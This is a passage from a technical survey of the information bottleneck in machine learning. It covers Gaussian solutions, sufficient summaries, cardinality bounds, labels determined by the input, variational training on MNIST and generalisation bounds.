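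*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) presents the bottleneck as a way to approximate minimal sufficient statistics, arguing that exact ones exist only for very special distributions. That restriction applies to Fisher's setting, in which the size of the summary should stay fixed as the data grow. For a label with a known joint distribution, p(y|x) is always a coarsest sufficient representation, but it may be too large to be useful. The bottleneck then offers a smaller representation and measures how much information about the label it loses.

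The link to the coarsest sufficient representation is also weaker for continuous inputs. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) cites a theorem that, for discrete variables, the minimal sufficient statistics are exactly the solutions of a bottleneck problem, and notes that only one direction of the theorem holds when X is continuous. The other direction can fail, as the Gaussian case shows.

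### The Gaussian solution

When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) solves the problem exactly. Globerson and Tishby had already proved that the best T is also Gaussian, so the problem reduces to choosing a linear map of X and the noise to add.

The map first converts X into uncorrelated coordinates S₁, S₂ and so on, each with variance 1 and each paired with one canonical correlation ρᵢ between X and Y. The representation then sends each coordinate with its own gain and independent noise of variance 1:

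Tᵢ = √aᵢ Sᵢ + noise.

One coordinate contributes ½ log(1 + a) to I(X;T) and ½ log(1 + a) − ½ log(1 + (1 − ρ²)a) to I(T;Y). Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

a = (ρ² − λ) / (λ(1 − ρ²)) if λ < ρ², and a = 0 otherwise.

The optimal representation therefore leaves out a coordinate until the weight on the representation's size falls below that coordinate's squared correlation with the label. The solutions for two coordinates with ρ² = 0.8 and ρ² = 0.4 are as follows.

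| Price λ | a for ρ² = 0.8 | a for ρ² = 0.4 | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 0 | 0.71 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0 | 1.29 bits | 0.79 bits |
| 0.2 | 15 | 1.67 | 2.71 bits | 1.21 bits |
| 0.05 | 75 | 11.67 | 4.96 bits | 1.46 bits |

The input has 1.53 bits of information about the label in total. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) interprets the point at which the second coordinate becomes active as the point where the label information still missing from the first coordinate equals the most the second can supply. At λ = 0.4, the first coordinate has 0.79 of its 1.16 bits, and the missing 0.37 equals the second coordinate's maximum. More generally, the formula for a implies that every active coordinate falls short of its maximum by the same amount, ½ log₂(1/(1 − λ)) bits.

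As λ approaches zero, the gains grow without limit, and so does I(X;T). Keeping all the label information in a continuous coordinate takes infinitely many bits, so no representation of finite size is sufficient here. But in the table, 4.96 bits are enough to keep 95% of the label information.

The two microphones from earlier are an example with one coordinate. For every λ, the best representation T is the difference between the recordings, plus noise. Since ρ² is 1/2, T carries information about the recordings only when λ is below 0.5. At λ = 0.25, the gain a is 2, and T keeps 0.29 of the 0.5 bits that the recordings carry about the label.

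Classical canonical correlation analysis uses the same directions as the bottleneck, but Chechik and colleagues note that it weights them by their correlations, whereas the bottleneck's weights also depend on the parameter that sets the trade-off between size and prediction. The two methods can therefore give the directions different relative importance.

Similar switches occur outside the Gaussian case, and *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) studies them for general distributions. In the running example, the first switch is at λ ≈ 0.48, and a single cell is best above it. This threshold is also a squared correlation, here between the label and its probability P(Y=1|x).

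### Solving the problem on a summary of the input

The updates need a row for every input, which is impractical if the inputs are images. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* proves that one can replace the input X with any sufficient summary U = F(X) and solve the problem for U without changing the trade-off curve or the best objective value at any trade-off weight.

The proof uses a fake input again. Take any representation T of the full input, draw x′ from p(x|u), and assign x′ to a cell as T would have. Call the result T′. Since U is sufficient, T′ is exactly as informative about the label as T. But T′ holds less information about the input, by exactly

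I(X;T) − I(X;T′) = I(X;T|U).

This is the information in T that distinguishes inputs with the same summary. In the running example, if a representation identifies the input exactly, averaging it within each of the three pairs removes the one bit that distinguished the members of each pair. Therefore, every best representation of the full input already depends on it only through U.

In the paper's example, the input consists of one relevant bit, which determines the label up to noise, and d random bits unrelated to the label. The input has 2^(d+1) possible values, while a summary that keeps only the relevant bit has two. Each random bit that a representation copies adds one bit to its size without improving prediction.

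The equality also holds for finite codes, not only in the limit of infinitely long sequences. For any number of inputs encoded together and any number of available messages, the lowest log loss achievable from U equals the lowest achievable from X. Harremoës and Tishby had sketched a version of the reduction in 2007, for finite sets and for summaries that drop one component of the input. These results require a summary known to be exactly sufficient, and the paper leaves the approximate case open.

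### A fixed representation for every price

Tavakoli and Bose address the approximate case. Training a new network for every value of the tradeoff parameter λ takes a lot of compute, so they ask whether one can fix U = F(X) once and fit only a small compressor from U to T for each λ. They define the gap at λ as the best objective achievable from X minus the best achievable from U.

If F has no deficit, the gap is zero for every weight on size, as the reduction implies. The converse also holds for finite inputs. If the gap is zero for every weight, F has no deficit, because as the weight approaches zero, the best T keeps nearly everything and the gap approaches ε, the label information that F lost.

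For a deficit above zero, the largest gap over all prices lies between two limits:

ε ≤ largest gap ≤ Φ(ε).

With K labels and all information in nats, write τ = √(ε/2). Then

Φ(ε) = τ ln(K − 1) + τ ln(1/τ) + (1 − τ) ln(1/(1 − τ)),

with a cap at ln K. The upper limit comes from the same fake-input argument. With an inexact summary, T′ has somewhat less label information than T. Pinsker's inequality limits the average total variation distance between the two label distributions to τ, and distributions that close can differ in entropy by at most Φ(ε).

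The upper limit is very loose. For the high merging, the deficit ε is 0.114 bits and the upper limit Φ(ε) is 0.72 bits, which is more than the 0.414 bits of information the input carries about the label. At λ = 0.2, the best objective is about 0.118 bits from the high merging and 0.13 bits from the full input, so the actual gap is about 0.01 bits. Even a deficit of 0.001 bits gives an upper limit of 0.13 bits. The theorem shows that the gap shrinks to zero with the deficit for any λ, but in practice the deficit itself is probably a better guide to how much a fixed representation can lower the objective.

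A zero gap also requires an unrestricted compressor. Tavakoli and Bose give an example in which the input is a pair of random signs and the label is their product, flipped 10% of the time. The product is sufficient, and the best compressor flips it at random with a probability that depends on the weight given to the representation's size. A compressor that adds Gaussian noise instead, as neural versions of the method usually do, is strictly worse whenever that weight is below 0.64, and changing F cannot fix this.

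### How many cells are needed

The method requires choosing the number of cells in advance. Witsenhausen and Wyner showed in 1975 that one more cell than inputs is enough to reach any point on the curve. The extra cell is sometimes needed to reach a given point, but never to maximise the objective for a fixed trade-off weight. Benger, Asoodeh and Chen (2023), in *The Cardinality Bound on the Information Bottleneck Representations is Tight*, traced the later claim that this cell is unnecessary to a confusion between the two problems.

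Their counterexample has at least three equally likely inputs, and the label equals the input except that noise sometimes replaces it with one of the others at random. The curve begins with a straight segment. To reach a point on that segment, T has to mix two strategies, sending a noisy copy of the input some of the time and a blank the rest of the time. The blank is the extra cell. Compressing harder therefore takes more cells here, not fewer. All points on a straight segment share one price, so the price alone cannot pick out a point on it. (When the input determines the label, the entire rising part of the curve is straight, which the next section takes up.)

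Tang and Chen (2026) settled the remaining case in *On the Cardinality of Optimal Representations in the Binary-Source Information Bottleneck* by proving that two cells suffice for an input with two values. For larger inputs, the count can be applied to a sufficient summary instead of the input itself. The running example has six inputs but only three label distributions, so four cells rather than seven are enough for every point on its curve.

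These exact counts don't help with images. *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function* (Hirche and Winter, 2020) allows a small error and groups together inputs whose label distributions lie within a total variation distance r of the same reference distribution. With K labels, (2/r)^K cells are enough to come within a stated distance of the whole curve, so for a given r the count depends only on the number of labels, however many inputs there are. For two labels and r = 0.01, the formula gives 40,000 cells and an error of up to 0.16 bits. Fifty are enough, because a distribution over two labels is a single number between 0 and 1, and fifty intervals of width 0.02 satisfy the theorem's condition equally well.

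In *Information-Distilling Quantizers*, Bhatt, Nazer and colleagues (2018) study how many cells are needed to keep a given fraction of I(X;Y) when each input goes to one cell. A fraction is more useful than an absolute error bound when the input is only weakly informative, since a loss of 0.01 bits may be all the information it had about the label. For a label with two values, they prove that a number of cells proportional to log(1/I(X;Y)) is always enough to keep any chosen fraction below 1, and that some distributions require that many.

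Two cells, one for each best guess, are not always enough, but they often do well. For example, when the label is ±1 with equal probability and the input is the label plus Gaussian noise, the sign of the input keeps at least 2/π (about 64%) of the input's information about the label at any noise level.

But suppose that the strength of the evidence varies widely. Let the input favour either label equally often, with P(Y=1|x) = ½(1 ± 2⁻ⁱ), where i runs from 1 for the strongest evidence to 10 for the weakest, and let each strength be four times as common as the next stronger one. Each strength then contributes about the same amount of information, because the information in weak evidence shrinks as the square of its size. A representation that keeps only the best guess of the label merges all ten strengths, so the rare strong cases are averaged with the much more common weak ones. It keeps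 about 30% of the information, and with 100 strengths it would keep about 3%. To avoid this loss, a representation needs separate cells for different strengths, and the number of strengths grows in proportion to log(1/I(X;Y)).

The constants in the theorem are loose. When an input carries 0.001 bits of information about the label, the theorem guarantees that 1,038 cells are enough to keep half of it, but the lower bound shows only that some inputs need at least three cells. In the running example, two cells keep 72% of the information.

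With K labels, Bhatt and colleagues show that keeping a fraction η of the information about the label takes roughly (log(K/I(X;Y)))^(η(K−1)) cells. Their proof that this growth rate is necessary covers only fractions below 1/(K − 1), and they conjecture that it is also necessary for fractions near 1. They also cite earlier results showing that the absolute loss of information with M cells is at most proportional to M^(−2/(K−1)). Doubling the number of cells cuts this bound to a quarter with two labels, but halving it with ten labels takes about 23 times as many cells.

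When there are two labels and each input is assigned to a cell deterministically, the best cells are always intervals of P(Y=1|x). One can therefore avoid local optima by sorting the inputs by that probability and using dynamic programming to find the best places to cut. For a fixed number of cells, the dynamic programming takes time proportional to the number of inputs. With many labels, finding the best assignment is NP-hard in general, even for two cells.

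## When the input determines the label

In many classification problems every input has one right label, so Y = f(X) for some function f. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, point out that the same is true of most training sets even when the labels are noisy, because each input occurs only once and has one recorded label. Y is not a function of X when annotators give the same input different labels, or when someone adds label noise on purpose. If Y = f(X), the bottleneck's trade-off curve between size and prediction has a very simple shape, and changing λ no longer moves the solution along the curve.

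In the running example, suppose that a, b, c and d always have label 1 and that e and f always have label 0. The input then has all H(Y) = 0.918 bits of information about the label, and the coarsest sufficient representation is {a,b,c,d}, {e,f}, which is a copy of the label. With the original noisy labels, this merging had a deficit of 0.114 bits. If the input determines the label, a representation is sufficient exactly when no cell contains inputs with different labels.

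### The shape of the curve

Two limits apply to any representation. I(T;Y) is at most I(X;T), by the data-processing inequality, and it is at most H(Y).

Kolchinsky and colleagues construct representations that reach these limits, using random blanks like those in the scheme that attains the rate-invariance bound. If T is the label with probability α and a blank otherwise, then

I(X;T) = I(T;Y) = α H(Y).

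As α goes from 0 to 1, these representations trace a straight line with slope 1 from the origin to the corner (H(Y), H(Y)). After the corner the curve is flat, because there is no more label information to gain. The most label information a representation of at most R bits can hold is therefore min{R, H(Y)}.

The reduction in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* gives the same result more quickly. The label is a sufficient summary of the input, so Y can replace X in the bottleneck problem, which makes I(X;T) and I(T;Y) the same quantity.

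Few problems have a curve this easy to write down. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026) prove in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* that computing the best value is NP-hard in general, both for a fixed size limit and for a fixed λ between 0 and 1. Approximating it is also NP-hard if the allowed error shrinks slightly faster than 1 over the number of inputs.

### One solution for every λ between 0 and 1

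For any representation and any λ between 0 and 1,

I(T;Y) − λ I(X;T) ≤ (1 − λ) I(T;Y) ≤ (1 − λ) H(Y).

The first step uses I(X;T) ≥ I(T;Y), and the second uses I(T;Y) ≤ H(Y). Both steps are equalities when T is a copy of the label. If λ is strictly between 0 and 1, any other optimal T must also have I(X;T) = I(T;Y) = H(Y), so it is at the corner too. In the modified running example, the result is {a,b,c,d}, {e,f} for both λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9.

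For a given λ, the method finds the point where a line of slope λ touches the curve from above. The curve's slope drops from 1 to 0 at the corner, so the line touches the curve there for every λ between 0 and 1.

At each extreme of λ, more than one point is optimal. When λ = 1, every representation on the rising line is optimal, including a constant. Ordinary training, which minimises log loss with no penalty on size, corresponds to λ = 0, where every representation that determines the label is optimal, including the full input.

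Someone who wants the corner, which is the coarsest sufficient representation, can find it with this method without tuning λ. But the method's behavior is a problem for someone who wants a smaller representation and expects to get one by raising λ.

Some noisy labels cause the same problem. Bruno and Vaccaro mention a label that equals the input except that it is erased with a fixed probability. If that probability is 20%, the curve is a straight line with slope 0.8, so any λ below 0.8 returns a full copy of the input and any λ above it returns a constant. Benger and colleagues found another case, where the classes are equally likely and the label is always a wrong class chosen at random. With ten classes, the curve is a straight line with a slope of about 0.046.

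### Trivial representations on the curve

One might expect an optimal representation of intermediate size to reveal something about the inputs, such as which classes are similar. Kolchinsky and colleagues use the example of ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include border collies, golden retrievers, teapots and coffeepots. One would probably expect a compressed representation to merge the two dog breeds before merging a dog with a teapot.

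The curve gives no reason to expect this. Suppose there are only these four classes, all equally common, and consider three representations:

- one that merges the two dogs and merges the two pots;
- one that merges the collie with the teapot and the retriever with the coffeepot;
- one that names the exact class half of the time and is otherwise blank.

All three representations hold one bit about the input and one bit about the label, so they are at the same point on the curve. The bottleneck objective depends only on these two numbers, so it cannot distinguish them. Finding natural groups requires some measure of similarity between classes, which the labels do not provide.

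The three representations have the same log loss but different error rates. The best guess from either pairing is wrong 50% of the time, and the best guess from the one with blanks is wrong 37.5% of the time.

Strouse and Schwab proposed a variant of the bottleneck that measures size by H(T) instead of I(X;T). This removes the blanks, because the randomness that produces them now counts towards the size. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the other difficulties remain, since any grouping of the classes, natural or not, is still on the curve, and a copy of the label is still optimal for every λ between 0 and 1.

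### Layers of a network with no errors

*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* proposed that the layers of a trained network spread out along the trade-off, with early layers keeping more label information and later layers compressing more. It demonstrated this on an artificial problem with noisy labels. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the layers cannot spread out this way in a network that classifies every input correctly.

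Each layer is computed from the one before it, so information about the label can't increase from one layer to the next. The network's guess is computed from the last layer. If the guess is always right, it has H(Y) bits of information about the label, so every layer must have at least that much. No layer can have more than H(Y), so they all have exactly H(Y).

Later layers can still hold less information about the input, so the layers may differ in size along the flat part of the curve. (Whether training actually compresses them is a separate dispute, which a later section covers.)

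The result holds for the data on which the network makes no errors, which is often the training set. If the network has shortcuts between layers, the result holds only if a "layer" means a group of units that all the information has to pass through. If the network makes a few errors, its layers can differ slightly in how much label information they keep. By Fano's inequality, if the network is wrong on 1% of inputs and there are ten classes, the last layer lacks at most 0.11 of the 3.32 bits of label information.

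### A squared penalty on size

To reach other points on the curve, Kolchinsky and colleagues propose maximising

I(T;Y) − λ I(X;T)².

Let F(r) be the largest I(T;Y) for a representation of size r. Where F is smooth, the best size satisfies F′(r) = 2λr. Because F is concave, F′(r) never rises as r grows, while 2λr always rises. They can therefore be equal at only one r, so each λ gives one size even if F is a straight line.

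When the input determines the label, F′(r) is 1 on the rising part of the curve, and the best size is 1/(2λ). If 1/(2λ) exceeds H(Y), the best solution is the corner, at r = H(Y). The representation therefore shrinks gradually as λ rises above 1/(2H(Y)), and λ can be greater than 1.

The squared penalty only makes every size reachable. A representation with random blanks is still as good as any other at the same point.

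### Both objectives on MNIST

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested both objectives on the MNIST handwritten digits. The representation was the output of two hidden units with added Gaussian noise, so they could plot it in the plane. They trained the network 20 times for each λ and kept the run with the best objective. They measure information in nats, so H(Y) is about 2.30.

With the ordinary objective, they found only three kinds of solution:

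- At λ = 0, the representation kept all the label information and about 8 nats about the input. The digits formed spread-out clusters.
- As soon as λ was above 0, the representation moved to the corner, with ten compact clusters, one for each digit.
- Above λ ≈ 0.45, all the inputs collapsed into a single cluster and the representation kept no information.

In theory, the collapse should happen at λ = 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute the difference to practical details such as errors in estimating I(X;T) and difficulty with optimisation. Optimisation seems the more likely cause. At λ = 0.5, the ten-cluster solution would score about 1.15 nats, while a constant representation scores 0, so training must have missed a much better solution that the same network had found at lower λ.

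Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, observed a smaller gap of this kind. They trained networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 after flipping 20% of the labels. The networks learned nothing when λ was above about 0.31, but the paper's formula puts the threshold at 0.36 or higher for two equally common digits. They note that a network with limited capacity behaves as if the labels were noisier than they are, which lowers the threshold.

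The squared objective gave solutions of several sizes.

| λ | Best size in theory (nats) | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.30 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.30 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The networks formed clusters rather than random blanks because a fixed function plus Gaussian noise cannot produce a blank at random. The clusters did not group similar digits. At λ = 0.5, one run produced a cluster of only 1s, a cluster of only 7s, and a third with all the other digits, while other runs grouped the digits differently.

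These solutions were close to the curve but generally held less information than the theory predicts. The three clusters at λ = 0.5 hold about 0.64 nats and score 0.43. Three clusters of six, two and two digits would hold 0.95 nats and score 0.50, so here too training did not find the best solution.

### The convex family

Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, generalise the squared penalty. They prove that one can reach every point on the rising part of any bottleneck curve by maximising

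I(T;Y) − λ u(I(X;T)),

where u is any increasing, strictly convex function, meaning that its slope keeps growing. The ordinary objective uses u(r) = r, which has a constant slope and so lacks this guarantee.

If the curve is known, there is an exact formula for the λ that gives a chosen size r:

λ = F′(r)/u′(r).

When the input determines the label, F′(r) = 1. With the exponential penalty u(r) = eʳ, the formula becomes λ = e⁻ʳ, so a representation of 1 nat needs λ ≈ 0.37. On MNIST, values of λ from 0.1 to 1 cover the whole rising part of the curve. But with the squared penalty, λ = 1/(2r), which grows without bound as r approaches 0.

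The choice of u involves a compromise. If u is nearly straight, the original problem returns in practice. If it grows very fast, many values of λ give almost the same size. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues use this second effect to aim for a chosen size r*, with the penalty

u(r) = exp(200(r − r*)).

For MNIST and r* = 2 bits, the formula gives 1.974 bits at λ = 1 and 1.963 bits at λ = 8. The method does not need the exact curve. It was also tried on TREC-6, a set of questions sorted into six categories, where some questions fit more than one category and the curve is unknown. With a target of 16 bits and λ = 1, the formula gives between 15.94 and 15.97 bits for any slope from 0.001 to 0.9.

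In Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues' MNIST experiments with power and exponential penalties, the size fell in steps as λ rose. The steps matched the number of clusters, but the researchers have no proof of why. They suggest starting from the λ in the formula and lowering it if training ends on too small a step.

### Labels that the input nearly determines

Kolchinsky and colleagues also prove approximate versions of their results. Suppose that the label differs from f(X) with probability δ/2, where δ is at most ½, and that there are K classes. Let

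g = 3δ log(1/δ) + 5δ log K.

For λ between 0 and 1, the best I(X;T) lies between H(Y) − g/(1 − λ) and H(Y) + g/λ. A representation that sometimes replaces f(X) with a blank comes within g of the curve at every value of I(X;T). If the network always predicts f(X), the label information in any two of its layers differs by at most δ log(K/δ).

These bounds are loose. With ten equally common classes and a label that is wrong 0.9% of the time, g is 0.61 bits, so at λ = 0.5 the theorem guarantees only that the size is within 1.2 bits of H(Y). When each wrong class is equally likely, Benger and colleagues' formula gives the exact values.

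| λ | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.32 bits | 3.22 bits |
| 0.9 | 3.20 bits | 3.12 bits |
| 0.98 | 1.66 bits | 1.63 bits |
| above 0.983 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Trying λ in steps of 0.1 would therefore give a near-copy of the label every time until the representation vanished at λ = 1, because most of the curve corresponds to values of λ between 0.9 and 0.983. Mixing the label with blanks also remains almost optimal. At a size of 1.66 bits, it keeps only 0.02 bits less label information than the best representation. The layers of a network that always guesses f(X) can differ in label information by at most 0.16 bits.

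The theorems require the labels to be nearly certain only on average, so a few rare inputs can have very noisy labels. In the original running example, the best guess is wrong 20% of the time. The theorems give no useful limit there, because g is about 3.6 bits, almost four times the entropy of the label.

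## Learning a compressed representation from samples

The bottleneck updates need p(y|x) for every input, which is unknown for data such as photographs. For years people used observed frequencies instead, but Shamir, Sabato and Tishby point out in *Learning and Generalization with the Information Bottleneck* that this had no error guarantees for finite samples. Neural versions of the method avoid needing these probabilities by learning approximations to the two distributions that are hard to compute, p(t) and p(y|t).

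### The variational bound

Maximising I(T;Y) − λ I(X;T) is the same as minimising H(Y|T) + λ I(X;T). *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces p(y|t) with a decoder g(y|t), a network that predicts the label from t. It replaces p(t) with a reference distribution r(t), usually a standard normal.

The decoder's average log loss, or cross-entropy, splits as log loss did earlier:

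cross-entropy = H(Y|T) + average of D(p(·|t) ‖ g(·|t)).

For the size term, write log p(t|x)/r(t) as log p(t|x)/p(t) + log p(t)/r(t) and average both parts:

average of D(p(t|x) ‖ r(t)) = I(X;T) + D(p(t) ‖ r(t)).

Call the left-hand side R. Then

cross-entropy + λR = H(Y|T) + λ I(X;T) + decoder error + λ × reference error.

The two errors are the divergences above, and divergences are never negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on the bottleneck objective. This bound is an average over examples, so samples are enough to estimate it.

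For the high merging in the running example, with λ = 0.2, the bottleneck objective is 0.697 + 0.2 × 0.918 = 0.881 bits. A reference that gives both cells probability ½ adds 0.016 bits, and a decoder that forecasts 0.9 for the merged cell instead of the correct 0.75 adds 0.089 bits. With both additions, the bound is 0.986 bits.

This gap depends on the encoder, so training can favour a worse representation that better matches the reference. For example, ten tight clusters, one for each digit, differ greatly from a single normal distribution, so a standard normal reference adds an extra penalty for them. One remedy is to fit the reference to the representations.

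*Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) instead subtracts the entropy of the decoder's predictions, capped at H(Y). The resulting bound is tighter than the usual loss, but only because the usual loss leaves out the constant H(Y). Subtracting H(Y) itself gives a bound at least as tight and does not change training. In practice, the new term penalizes overconfident predictions.

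### One training step

Suppose that T is a single number, the label is 0 or 1, and λ = 0.05.

1. The encoder reads an image and outputs a mean μ = 1.5 and a standard deviation σ = 0.5.
2. The program draws noise ζ from a standard normal distribution, say 0.4, and computes t = μ + σζ = 1.7.
3. The decoder reads t and gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, which costs ln(1/0.8) = 0.223 nats.
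4. The divergence from the reference is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) = 1.443 nats.
5. The loss is 0.223 + 0.05 × 1.443 = 0.295 nats.
6. Backpropagation computes how the loss changes with μ and σ, and then with every weight in the network.

If a small increase in t lowers the log loss at a rate of 0.2, the log loss term raises μ at that rate, while the penalty lowers it at a rate of λμ = 0.075. The penalty also raises σ towards 1. An actual training step averages these effects over a batch of images before changing the weights. Derivatives can pass through the random draw because step 2 puts all the randomness in ζ, which does not depend on the weights (the "reparameterization trick").

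Alemi and colleagues tried this on MNIST with 256 coordinates and λ = 0.001. The test error on 10,000 digits was 1.13%, against 1.38% for an ordinary network and 1.34% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. With a smaller λ the network overfitted, and with λ above about 0.01 the error rose sharply. By the estimate R, the best networks kept between 10 and 100 bits about each image. Since 3.3 bits are enough to name a digit, these networks were far from the coarsest sufficient representation.

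### Two alternatives

Plain cross-entropy training is the case λ = 0. Cross-entropy equals H(Y|X) plus the deficit plus the decoder error, so minimising it already pushes the network towards a sufficient representation, but it has no term that favours merging inputs. *A Graph Sufficiency Perspective for Neural Networks* (Shen and Dong, 2025) proves that ordinary layers can be sufficient without any compression term. The result holds for infinitely wide layers, and for finite-width layers when the inputs fall into separate convex regions and the weights are suitably chosen. Training may not find such weights.

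Deep sufficient dimension reduction has no decoder. Huang and colleagues train the network to maximise the distance covariance between T and Y,

E|T−T′||Y−Y′| − 2 E|T−T′||Y−Y″| + E|T−T′| E|Y−Y′|,

where the primes mark independent copies. It is zero exactly when T and Y are independent, and one can estimate it from pairwise distances in a batch. A second term pushes T towards a standard normal distribution. Without it, the network could multiply its outputs by ten and so raise the distance covariance tenfold. This second term does not limit I(X;T), so the only control on size is the number of coordinates.

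| Method | Control on size | Best choice when |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | width of the layer | only the accuracy of the prediction matters |
| Variational bottleneck | λ | T must take few bits to store or send, or the network overfits |
| Deep sufficient dimension reduction | number of coordinates | the label is a number or a vector, or simple methods will reuse T |

Huang and colleagues fed their representations to linear regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers. They report better predictions than linear dimension reduction in regression and standard deep networks in classification. Zhou and colleagues also use distance covariance, but to hide a sensitive attribute, by subtracting the attribute's distance covariance with T from the objective.

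### A frozen representation with one small compressor per price

A variational network is trained for one value of λ. Tavakoli and Bose proved conditions under which one fixed representation can work for every value of λ, and they tested the idea on four ten-class image datasets: MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (both photographs of objects and animals). They used 5,000 training images from each dataset, eight values of λ from 0.005 to 0.5, and ten random seeds.

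A small convolutional network was first trained with plain cross-entropy and then frozen. Its output, ten class probabilities, was the fixed representation. A small compressor and a small decoder were then trained for each λ. The compressor turns the ten probabilities into 32 noisy numbers. The baseline was a complete variational network trained from scratch for each λ.

Averaged over the four datasets and all compression penalties, the frozen representation reached 65.6% accuracy, against 57.3% for the variational networks. The average results at each penalty show where the difference comes from.

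| λ | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, variational | Cross-entropy, frozen | Cross-entropy, variational | R, frozen | R, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 71.3% | 69.6% | 1.01 | 0.90 | 14.0 | 18.8 |
| 0.019 | 70.6% | 67.6% | 1.06 | 0.94 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.070 | 68.4% | 61.9% | 1.13 | 1.07 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.26 | 60.1% | 42.4% | 1.29 | 1.49 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 46.4% | 27.6% | 1.54 | 1.91 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

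Cross-entropy and R are in nats. Many of the variational networks collapsed at high values of λ. On CIFAR-10 at λ = 0.5, R was zero and their accuracy was close to chance. The frozen pipeline did not collapse, so its average lead over the variational networks depends on how many high values of λ the grid contains. Over the four lowest values, the lead is 2.8 points.

With the same λ, the two methods also produce representations of different sizes. When Tavakoli and Bose compared them at equal R, the cross-entropies were nearly the same for R below about 2.5 nats, and the variational networks did better above about 3 nats. They conclude that the end-to-end networks compress better at those higher rates.

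With weak compression, the variational networks also gave more trustworthy probabilities. At λ = 0.005, expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, was about 0.09 to 0.11 for the frozen pipelines and 0.03 to 0.04 for the variational networks. This is likely because the frozen network had already overfitted its 5,000 images, and the compressor was trained on its overconfident outputs for those same images.

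The frozen pipeline needed 7.7 times fewer arithmetic operations for all eight values of λ, but it was only 2.1 times faster (141 seconds against 293) because fitting many small networks adds overhead. A single network that receives λ as an input reached 60.9% with a lower average cross-entropy than either method, but took 489 seconds. Freezing is better for many values of λ or strong compression, while training the whole network is better for one low value of λ and reliable probabilities.

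### Why training data make everything look lossless

In most training sets, each input occurs only once, so the input appears to determine the label, as explained in the previous section. Any model that fits its training set therefore seems to keep all the information about the label.

Nikolaou demonstrates this with the 19-bit example from earlier, in which noise flips 15% of the labels. Five learners trained on 4,096 examples. Each learner's score is the mutual information between its predictions and the training labels, divided by the entropy of those labels.

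| Learner | Training error | Score on training data | Excess error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.1 points |
| Random forest | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.5 points |
| Gradient boosting | 0.1% | 0.99 | 6.4 points |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.1% | 0.99 | 12.5 points |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.1% | 0.99 | 13.1 points |

The first learner returns the stored label if it has seen the input before, and otherwise takes a majority vote among training examples with the same relevant feature. Its training error is about 0.1% because a few inputs repeat with conflicting labels. Among 4,096 examples drawn from 2¹⁹ possible inputs, one expects about 16 repeated pairs, a quarter of them with conflicting labels, which gives about four errors.

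Training data can also make an exact merge appear to lose information, as when c and d in the running example happen to have different recorded labels.

The five learners differ in how much their predictions at a new input change when they train on a different sample. Nikolaou measures this by the entropy of the prediction, which is 0.007 bits for the first learner and 0.660 for the decision tree. The measure requires no held-out labels, so it can help choose between models when labels are scarce. It does not estimate the deficit, and it can mislead when a candidate underfits, since a model can be consistently wrong.

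### The cost of extra cells

As with the 70-cell representation, each extra cell adds about 1/(2n) nats of log loss with n examples and a two-valued label. Merging two cells removes that loss but adds the deficit, so a slightly inexact merge can improve predictions. Suppose two equally common cells have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.50. Merging them adds a deficit of 0.00125 nats, which is less than 1/(2n) when n is below about 400. The merged cell therefore predicts better on average than the separate cells below that number of examples, and worse above it.

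This drawback doesn't show up in the training data. Even if a representation T with k cells is unrelated to a two-valued label, it appears to hold about (k − 1)/(2n) nats about that label in a training set of n samples. Picking the representation with the most label information on the training set therefore tends to give one with too many cells.

### Bounds on what a sample can guarantee

Shamir and colleagues proved that the bottleneck can find concise representations that generalise well from fewer examples than are needed to estimate the full joint distribution. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) builds on those bounds. Leaving out constants, the error in an estimate of I(T;Y) from n examples is at most the number of cells times the number of labels, divided by √n. This bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs, and by Hirche and Winter's result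 the number of cells need not grow with the number of inputs either.

With two labels and 10,000 examples, this bound gives 0.06 for three cells and 1.4 for 70 cells, and 1.4 is more information than the label has. The 2015 paper concludes that compression is necessary for generalisation, but that does not follow from an upper bound. The 70-cell representation lost only about 0.0035 nats to estimation error at this sample size.

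The number of cells is a poor measure for a neural network, so later work tried I(X;T). One conjecture was that the generalisation gap, the loss on new data minus the loss on the training set, is at most about √(2^I(X;T)/(2n)). *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) explains that the conjecture fails if the encoder learns from the same training set. Suppose T is one bit, equal to the recorded label for each training input and to a random bit chosen once for each other input. Then I(X;T) is at most one bit and T fits the training set perfectly, but if the labels are balanced, T is wrong half the time on new inputs.

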